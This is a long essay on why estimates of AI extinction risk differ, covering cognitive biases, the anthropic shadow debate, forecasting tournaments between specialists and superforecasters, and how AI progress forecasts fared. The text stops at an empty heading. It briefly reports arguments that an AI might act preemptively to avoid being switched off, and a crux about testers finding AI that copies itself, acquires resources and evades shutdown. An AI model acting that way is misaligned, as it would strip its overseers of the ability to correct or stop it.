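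People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether an English word is more likely to begin with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people said it was more likely to begin with R, because words that do are easier to recall, but R is more common as the third letter. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Their errors closely followed how often newspapers reported each kind of death. Films about murderous machines, and news stories that cite them, would push estimates of AI risk up in the same way. People in the study also underestimated common, undramatic causes of death, so availability might lower estimates for a gradual loss of control, which is hard to dramatize in a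 film.

Availability can also make people neglect dangers they have never seen. In a 1962 field study, Kates found that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen, and many refused to buy flood insurance even when subsidies made it very cheap. Yudkowsky suggests that people likewise underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

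In the chapter, he describes an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It loses $10.20 on average, but an investor who buys it 34 times has an even chance of never seeing a loss. Anyone who judged it by such a loss-free record would probably want to buy more.

Hindsight bias makes past events look more predictable than they were. In 1975 Fischhoff and Beyth gave students an account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely they would have thought each of four outcomes. Students who had been told that a particular outcome was the real one gave it a much higher probability than other students did. Kamin and Rachlinski later asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought it was negligent not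 to take precautions, compared with 57% of those who also knew that the flood had happened. Telling people to avoid hindsight made no difference.

Hindsight bias probably lowers estimates of AI risk. People who see few surprises in history will expect few in the future. Earlier technologies that people survived also look obviously safe in retrospect, which makes their safe outcomes seem a better guide to AI than they are. After a serious AI accident, however, the bias would raise estimates, and people would give too much credit to anyone who had predicted something similar.

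The experiments on scope neglect measure how much people care about an outcome, not how likely they think it is. Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have pictured one exhausted bird and based their answer on that image. Scope neglect would therefore make society do too little about extinction even if everyone's estimate of the risk were correct. It might also raise those estimates, if people picture a billion deaths and human extinction as much the same disaster and give both a similar probability.

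Liking or disliking a technology can also distort a person's estimate of its risks. Finucane and colleagues found that when people read that a technology such as nuclear power had greater benefits, they also judged it less risky, although the text didn't mention risks. Yudkowsky admits he made this mistake. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and wasn't worried about it at all. Enthusiastic developers may make the same mistake today, while people who dislike AI companies may overestimate the danger.

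These errors don't all point one way, so anyone can use the list selectively. The chapter warns of this, citing experiments by Taber and Lodge in which politically knowledgeable students were more prone to biased reasoning about gun control and affirmative action, because they had more knowledge to use against opposing arguments. A sceptic who says films have inflated researchers' fears and a worried researcher who says sceptics underestimate the risk, as people on flood plains do, may both be right.

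### Survivors and their records

The eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 75,000 years ago may have left only a few thousand people alive. If it had killed everyone, nobody would have been left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that records of past disasters therefore understate the danger. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the region of histories that we couldn't have observed.

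Their example assumes a 50% chance of a Toba-sized eruption in a given million years, and a 10% chance that humanity survives one. Of 1,000 such planets, shown in the first column of the table below, 500 have an eruption, and the inhabitants survive on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with survivors, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows as the eruptions become deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate for events that nobody could survive.

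| | Planets with a 50% chance of eruption | Planets with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, inhabitants survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, inhabitants die | 450 | 90 |

The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that survivors should correct their estimates. The second column shows why. A scientist might know that her planet belongs to one of the two groups and find no trace of an eruption. The safer group has 900 such planets and the other has 500, so her evidence favours the safer group by a factor of 1.8. She would get the same factor if eruptions were harmless.

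The shadow appears only if she ignores part of her evidence. Among inhabited planets, 99% of the safer group and 91% of the more dangerous group have had no eruption, so the clean record alone favours the safer group by a factor of only 1.09. But she also knows that her planet is inhabited, as are 910 of the safer planets and only 550 of the others, which favours the safer group by a factor of 1.65. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.8 again. Thomas argues that the evidence from being inhabited always offsets the weakening of the clean record, and that people who see a bias have forgotten to count that evidence.

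Defenders can reply that we couldn't have found ourselves on a dead planet, so our survival isn't evidence about how common deadly eruptions are. Similarly, if small fish slip through a net's holes, catching only large fish is no evidence that the pond has no small ones. Thomas answers that we should judge by the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had different evidence. A Martian who watched the Earth from safety could have seen humanity die out, and would count humanity's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A human with the same information about the Earth should agree with the Martian.

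*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Her survival suggests she has the safer gun, so she has reason to keep it for the next round. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000 games. One commenter objected that we see only the worlds we can live in, but later withdrew the argument.

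The reply depends on a principle that philosophers dispute. Thomas thinks people should match their confidence to known chances in ordinary situations, without first imagining that they don't know who or where they are. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the bias can return if there are very many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. *A Pin and a Balloon* still defends the shadow and puts the effect at one to two orders of magnitude in most plausible cases. Thomas has the better argument, mainly because anyone who rejects it has to explain why the roulette player shouldn't keep her gun.

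Even if the anthropic shadow were real, it would hardly affect estimates of AI risk. Ćirković and colleagues apply it to hazards that could have destroyed us or our ancestors and whose frequency we estimate mainly from records on Earth, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They class AI as a human-made danger and focus on natural ones. AI has had no chance to wipe out earlier civilizations here, and for its first 70 years the systems were too weak to kill everyone, so the record has no missing AI catastrophes to correct for. The argument also doesn't apply to permanent disempowerment, which would leave people alive to notice it.

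The anthropic shadow could matter indirectly, through the track record of extinction predictions. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures however dangerous the past had been. On Thomas's view, these failures still count, since our survival is evidence that past dangers were small. But AI shares few causes with those dangers, so the failures are only weak evidence about AI risk.

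The same limit applies to the best base rate for extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use humanity's 200,000 years of survival to conclude that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. The total natural risk by 2100 is then at most about 0.5%, and probably less than 0.1%. Thomas thinks their estimate needs no correction for anthropic shadow. The estimate covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and even unknown natural dangers, because humanity faced them throughout that time, but it gives no upper bound on the risk from a technology invented in the last century.

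## Why specialists and superforecasters disagree

Worried and unworried people don't agree on an estimate from the historical record, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried debate instead. Its 2022 tournament, the XPT, ran from June to October with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The specialists knew more about the dangers, and the superforecasters had more practice with probabilities. The two groups' estimates hardly moved closer together, though they should have if each group had learned from the other.

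### Four months of debate

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made their own forecasts. They then joined teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone could read the other teams' forecasts and discussions and revise once more.

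The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Participants could not wait until 2100 to collect a prize, so for later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which pays those who best predict what other superforecasters and specialists will answer. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists who answered. As before, a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

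| Event and deadline | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 1.8 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 5.3 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 3.6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.1 |

These figures are easy to confuse with the medians for specialists in all fields, who put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and a catastrophe from any cause at 20%. The superforecasters' medians for the same two questions were 1% and 9%.

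As the deadline gets later, the gap between the groups grows in percentage points but shrinks in log-odds. Some of the large log-odds gap for 2030 probably means little, since the "1 in X" experiment gave good reason to distrust anyone's choice between 0.1% and 0.0001%. The figures for 2100 are more informative, and dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of a catastrophe suggests that AI specialists expect about 25% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about 18%. A ratio of medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' ratios, but the groups seem to disagree mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether it would then kill everyone else.

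In the teams' written explanations, skeptical participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, and that governments would keep AI away from critical systems. Worried participants replied that those systems would work so much better with AI that people would give AI control of them anyway. They also argued that an AI might act first to prevent people from switching it off, and would need to succeed only once.

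Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades.

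The format may also have helped the disagreement persist. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. His teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had wanted video calls because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread. Disagreement after four months of these exchanges is weaker evidence that the two sides had run out of good arguments than disagreement after four months of real conversation would be.

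The groups agreed more about where to direct resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

### The case for trusting the superforecasters

Clancy thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right and the specialists wrong. His analysis is about engineered pandemics, but most of his reasons would apply equally to AI.

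One reason is the general pessimism that showed up in worried participants' estimates for asteroids and other natural disasters. The tournament's other questions allow a further check, because if AI specialists gave high estimates mainly because of what they know about AI, the gap should be unusually large for AI. In this table each estimate comes from specialists in the relevant field:

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Gap in log-odds |
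|---|---|---|---|
| A natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.62% | 0.9 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% | 1.0 |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.13% | 1.8 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2.0 |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 2.1 |

Specialists and superforecasters disagree almost as much about extinction by nuclear war as about extinction by AI. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and their effects are far better understood than those of a future superintelligence, so special insight into AI can't be the whole explanation. The size of the disagreement seems to depend more on how extreme the event is. That is consistent with people who study catastrophes being generally pessimistic, and with superforecasters being more willing to give very small probabilities. Specialists could answer that anyone who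 studies a danger closely discovers more ways for it to happen. But dividing a danger into many scenarios may also make it seem more likely to them than it is.

Clancy also points out that superforecasters, unlike many specialists, find out when their forecasts fail. But that feedback is of limited use here. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the 2011 to 2015 tournament that the idea of superforecasting came from. Its questions were mostly about geopolitical events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. Forecasters learn from such questions to distinguish 30% from 50%, but not 0.1% from 1%. If a forecaster says 0.1% for events that really have a 1% chance, she needs about 300 resolved questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event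 that raises doubts about her estimates.

Short deadlines also reward people for expecting little to change. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year rarely happens during a one-year tournament, but it has a 79% chance of happening between 2022 and 2100. Good forecasters know this arithmetic, but they can't learn from their training whether AI will make the yearly chance much higher than it used to be. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the XPT's short-range questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so that accuracy doesn't favour either side of this argument.

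Clancy also bases an argument for the lower estimates on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well forecasters predict other people's answers. Among superforecasters, the best-scoring fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst-scoring fifth put it at 7%. Among specialists, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy thinks the best predictors probably understand their opponents' arguments best, which would make their low estimates more credible.

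Superforecasters' better scores at predicting other people's forecasts may have a less flattering explanation. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own estimate is far above everybody else's will predict the others' estimates badly. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than specialists only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The two groups predicted specialists' forecasts about equally well.

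This can't explain everything. If people had assumed that others agreed with them, the best scores would have gone to those whose own estimate of extinction risk from AI was around 1%, between the two groups' medians. The top fifth of predictors instead had medians below both, at 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI specialists. But only five AI specialists were in that top fifth, so their median could easily be a fluke.

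Clancy's last reason is the record of specialists in other fields, which he calls scant. Rhys asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the result. Ackerman and colleagues asked futurists and biosecurity experts for the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and the lower ends to 1.23. Apparently one attack happened. If attacks are independent, a single attack is about twice as likely under the lower estimates as under the midpoints, which is only weak evidence for the lower ones.

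### Who took part and who left

The superforecasters may have given low estimates because they didn't understand AI. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten) that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before. He thought even some of the "AI experts" might just make robot arms, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too short for even a smart person to absorb the subject. This would fit Field's finding that AI researchers who don't know the vocabulary of AI safety tend to be less concerned. One participant made the opposite complaint, that most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

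The specialists were an unusual group too. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the threshold model, this kind of recruitment raises a group's median estimate even if its members have no special knowledge.

Specialists also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters (51% versus 19%). A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an academic. The specialists who stayed might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone.

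Dropout probably explains some of the gap, but it is very unlikely to explain most of it. Suppose the estimates of all the specialists who started had a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units. In the most extreme case, where everyone who left was less worried than everyone who stayed, dropout would have raised the specialists' median by about 1.4 units, two thirds of the 2.1-unit gap for extinction by AI. If instead 60% of the more worried half and 38% of the less worried half stayed, the median would have risen by about 0.5 units. Dropout among superforecasters could have widened the gap by at most another 0.5 units, if the most worried fifth left.

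Some forecasters with excellent records also give high estimates. Another reader noted that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, had both done very well in Alexander's annual contests, and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster's 0.38%. The reader admitted that this was a small sample and that he might have noticed it because he shared their concern.

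### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and AI risk as the only subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism community.

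The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe, which excludes a future in which AI rules a large and prosperous human population.

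| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap fell from 5.8 log-odds units to 5.3, but the debate did not cause all of that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

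Rosenberg and colleagues report that by the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which they consider moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement comes from ignorance or lack of effort. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's own first point, that survival requires many things to go right. If the sceptics never took in that point, they may have kept treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs a long chain of events. That framing alone can change an estimate by two log-odds units.

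The institute chose superforecasters who strongly disagreed with the concerned group, and people with firm views are the hardest to persuade. Another reader thought it very telling that the case for alarm had not persuaded smart people with good forecasting records, but it would be more telling if the institute had picked them at random. The concerned participants also had firm views, and they may have had more to lose by changing their minds, because many people in AI safety have built their careers on the danger.

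### Why the next few years may not settle it

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most had to be answerable by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if testers found no such AI, because several more years would have passed without these abilities appearing.

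Even this question did little to close the gap. For a typical pair of opponents, the expected difference in their estimates fell by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Probability theory explains why it is so hard to do better. If people reason consistently, their estimate today equals the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. In an example from the study, someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't, and the weighted average of those two figures is 25%. Suppose a sceptic also gives the event a 20% chance. His average future estimate equals his present one too, so the expected gap between them can't be smaller than it is now. News can be expected to narrow the gap between two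 people's estimates only if they already disagree about how likely that news is.

The most and least worried participants in the XPT mostly agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators and expected similar things to happen by 2030, but they disagreed about what would follow. In the collaboration, the concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. AI's near-term effects on the economy, though often debated, weren't strong cruxes for either group. Both groups had a highly informative crux in whether their own peers would change their minds. Following people whose judgment one trusts may be sensible, but it could also keep each camp's views from changing, because its members are all waiting for one another.

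### A dispute about speed

The dates in the table may be the most useful result of the collaboration. Both groups were almost 90% sure that AI would outperform people in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100. The concerned group expected AI to take over as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. Sceptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. More generally, they assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

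The near agreement about the next thousand years is weak evidence of a shared view. "Severe harm" included either halving the population or making people so miserable that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10, so the groups could have been thinking of quite different futures. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, either. But the answers help explain the sceptics' low figure for 2100. If they spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, only about 2.3% would fall before 2100, and most of that would probably be for harms milder than an existential catastrophe.

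Timing may also explain part of the disagreement. In a survey of XPT participants after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the median AI specialist put it at 2%, a gap of 2.2 log-odds units. When the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while specialists put it at 6% and 7%. The gap for 2200 is only 0.9 units. More than half of the disagreement thus seems to disappear once people assume that the technology exists and allow it enough time, though the later questions didn't say that AI had to be the cause, so other dangers may account for some of the convergence.

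### What forecasters said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows the same dependence on speed. It reports the ninth wave of the institute's LEAP survey, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Specialists estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, first assuming slow progress up to 2030, then assuming rapid progress over the same period. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares their medians with those from the XPT, which made no assumption about speed.

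| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP specialists, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP specialists, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The 2026 specialists' risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 are close to those of the 2022 superforecasters if progress is slow and to those of the 2022 AI specialists if it is rapid. Changing the assumed speed moves their median for 2100 by 1.7 log-odds units, almost the whole XPT gap of 1.8. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of future is and still differ almost as much as the XPT groups did, but only if one were nearly certain of slow progress and the other nearly certain of rapid progress.

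The LEAP specialists' estimate without any assumption about speed presumably lies between 2% and 10%, below the AI specialists' 12% in 2022. Specialists may have moved towards superforecasters, but these were different people, so LEAP may just have recruited a less worried group. The institute highlights only the specialists' figures for this question, so we can't tell from them whether the superforecasters have moved too.

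The institute does compare all three groups on a smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave the highest median estimate, 70%, compared with 62% for specialists and 35% for the public. Assuming such an event occurs, both specialists and superforecasters saw a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035, most often through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks. They also agreed on a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

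Superforecasters don't seem to be complacent about AI in general. They think serious accidents are likely but doubt that these will grow into something millions of times deadlier. If they still put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, as they did in 2022, they expect one in only about 1% of the futures that contain at least a smaller disaster. Some LEAP forecasters similarly expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Predicting whether governments and companies would respond in time requires understanding politics as much as technology, and AI specialists have no obvious advantage in doing so.

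### Inferring bias from the gap

The two XPT groups' median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 are 2.1 log-odds units apart. If the evidence supports a single probability, at least one median must be wrong by more than a unit. An outsider can't tell which one from the gap alone, and both could be wrong in opposite directions, with the well-supported value near 1%.

The evidence for bias is more direct for the specialists than for the superforecasters. The specialists joined a field that attracts worried people, many came from one movement, and half dropped out. People who fear AI also give higher estimates for asteroids, and nuclear specialists differ from superforecasters on extinction about as much as AI specialists do. Most of this suggests that the specialists' estimates are too high. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions with moderate probabilities,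 and they may rely too much on the world changing slowly. Their record therefore doesn't support 0.38% in particular, but this gives less reason to think that the right number is higher, unless AI progress turns out to be faster than they assumed.

An outsider might therefore reasonably trust the superforecasters more, but her own estimate could still be well above theirs. If she applies Clancy's odds to AI and gives a 75% chance that the superforecasters' 0.38% is right and a 25% chance that the specialists' 3% is right, her estimate should be about 1%. That is nearly three times the superforecasters' figure, and more than two thirds of it comes from the possibility that the specialists are right.

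## How past forecasts about AI have turned out

Many of the people who estimated extinction risk in the 2022 XPT also made forecasts that can now be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The AI questions can be used to test one assumption behind the superforecasters' low estimates, that AI would improve fairly slowly.

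### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The two groups differed on AI, however. The table shows the probability each gave to the progress that occurred.

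| What AI achieved by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

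Giving a low probability to something that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, because unlikely things do happen. If each figure is the chance of progress at least this fast, a calibrated forecaster's figures would fall evenly between 0% and 100% and average about 50%. Four independent figures would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters' did, only about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less, as the specialists' did, about one time in 25. But these four aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If we treat them as a single forecast, the chance of a figure that low is about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the specialists. The superforecasters therefore probably underestimated the speed of AI progress, while the specialists may just have been unlucky.

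Forecasters don't always err in this direction. Open Philanthropy published a similar test of AI forecasts from the website Metaculus. The test found no evidence of bias either way, because the true values were spread evenly enough across the forecast ranges.

Specialists also expected more change than superforecasters in climate technology, but there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made them more accurate about AI because AI did progress quickly.

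Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such formulas. A formula that always predicts no change would also be correct about human extinction in every year before it happened.

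The lack of correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of existential risk is fairly informative. With 169 participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so the institute could have missed a weak link but probably not a strong one. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

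### Between the panels and the scenario

LEAP's newer forecasts have also tended to be too slow. In late 2025 its median specialist expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

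The specialists' forecast was too low, though probably by less than the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks suggests. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The forecast was also for the highest score by any model, which the optimizer's curse tends to inflate.

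METR's measure of task length is a better test. It estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before AI systems succeed less than 80% of the time. When the eighth LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median specialist expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The specialists had allowed for slightly more than one doubling in eight months, and almost 90% of it had come within three weeks. (Mythos was not built in three weeks, of course. The record jumps when METR tests a new model.)

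Superforecasters no longer consistently expect slower AI progress than specialists do. In the same survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while specialists expected this by 2030. Panelists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, and many of them rated it again nine months later. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the specialists' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

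People who were already worried about AI have a mixed record too. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began collecting forecasts for 2025 and received 421 sets of answers, mainly from its own followers. Three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction. If fear of AI went with exaggerated expectations, these people should have predicted too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with what happened:

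| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
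| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents overestimated progress on only one of the five tests, underestimated revenue by almost half, and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so one year of results gave little evidence about which group is right about the longer run.

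Some forecasts, however, have predicted faster progress than occurred. The best-known is AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and become superintelligent within the year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

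The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Fifteen individual predictions give a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the forecasters preferred to average over categories. The result also depends on how one treats an error in one of their graphs. METR's task lengths grew at 66% of the pace the graph showed, but at 104% of the pace the underlying model implied. The forecasters graded themselves, and people tend to grade their own work leniently, so their finding that progress was slower than the scenario predicted is more believable than the opposite finding would have been.

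The grade has since risen. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put AI progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and in November it titled its next update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to its list of posts. Another forecast of AGI by 2027, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), has fared reasonably well. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that openly available models would fall behind), two as open and two as too early to grade.

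In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August, she judged in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, but they were far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

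Her count of successes is less striking than her judgment. The ten probabilities add up to five successes by December, or about three by mid-August if successes arrive evenly. She found two clear successes, one probable one, and one in mathematics that she considered achieved in spirit, which is roughly what she had forecast. The estimate of 30–50% relies on her sense of how close the other tasks are, and she notes that easily specified tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

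### The record on harm

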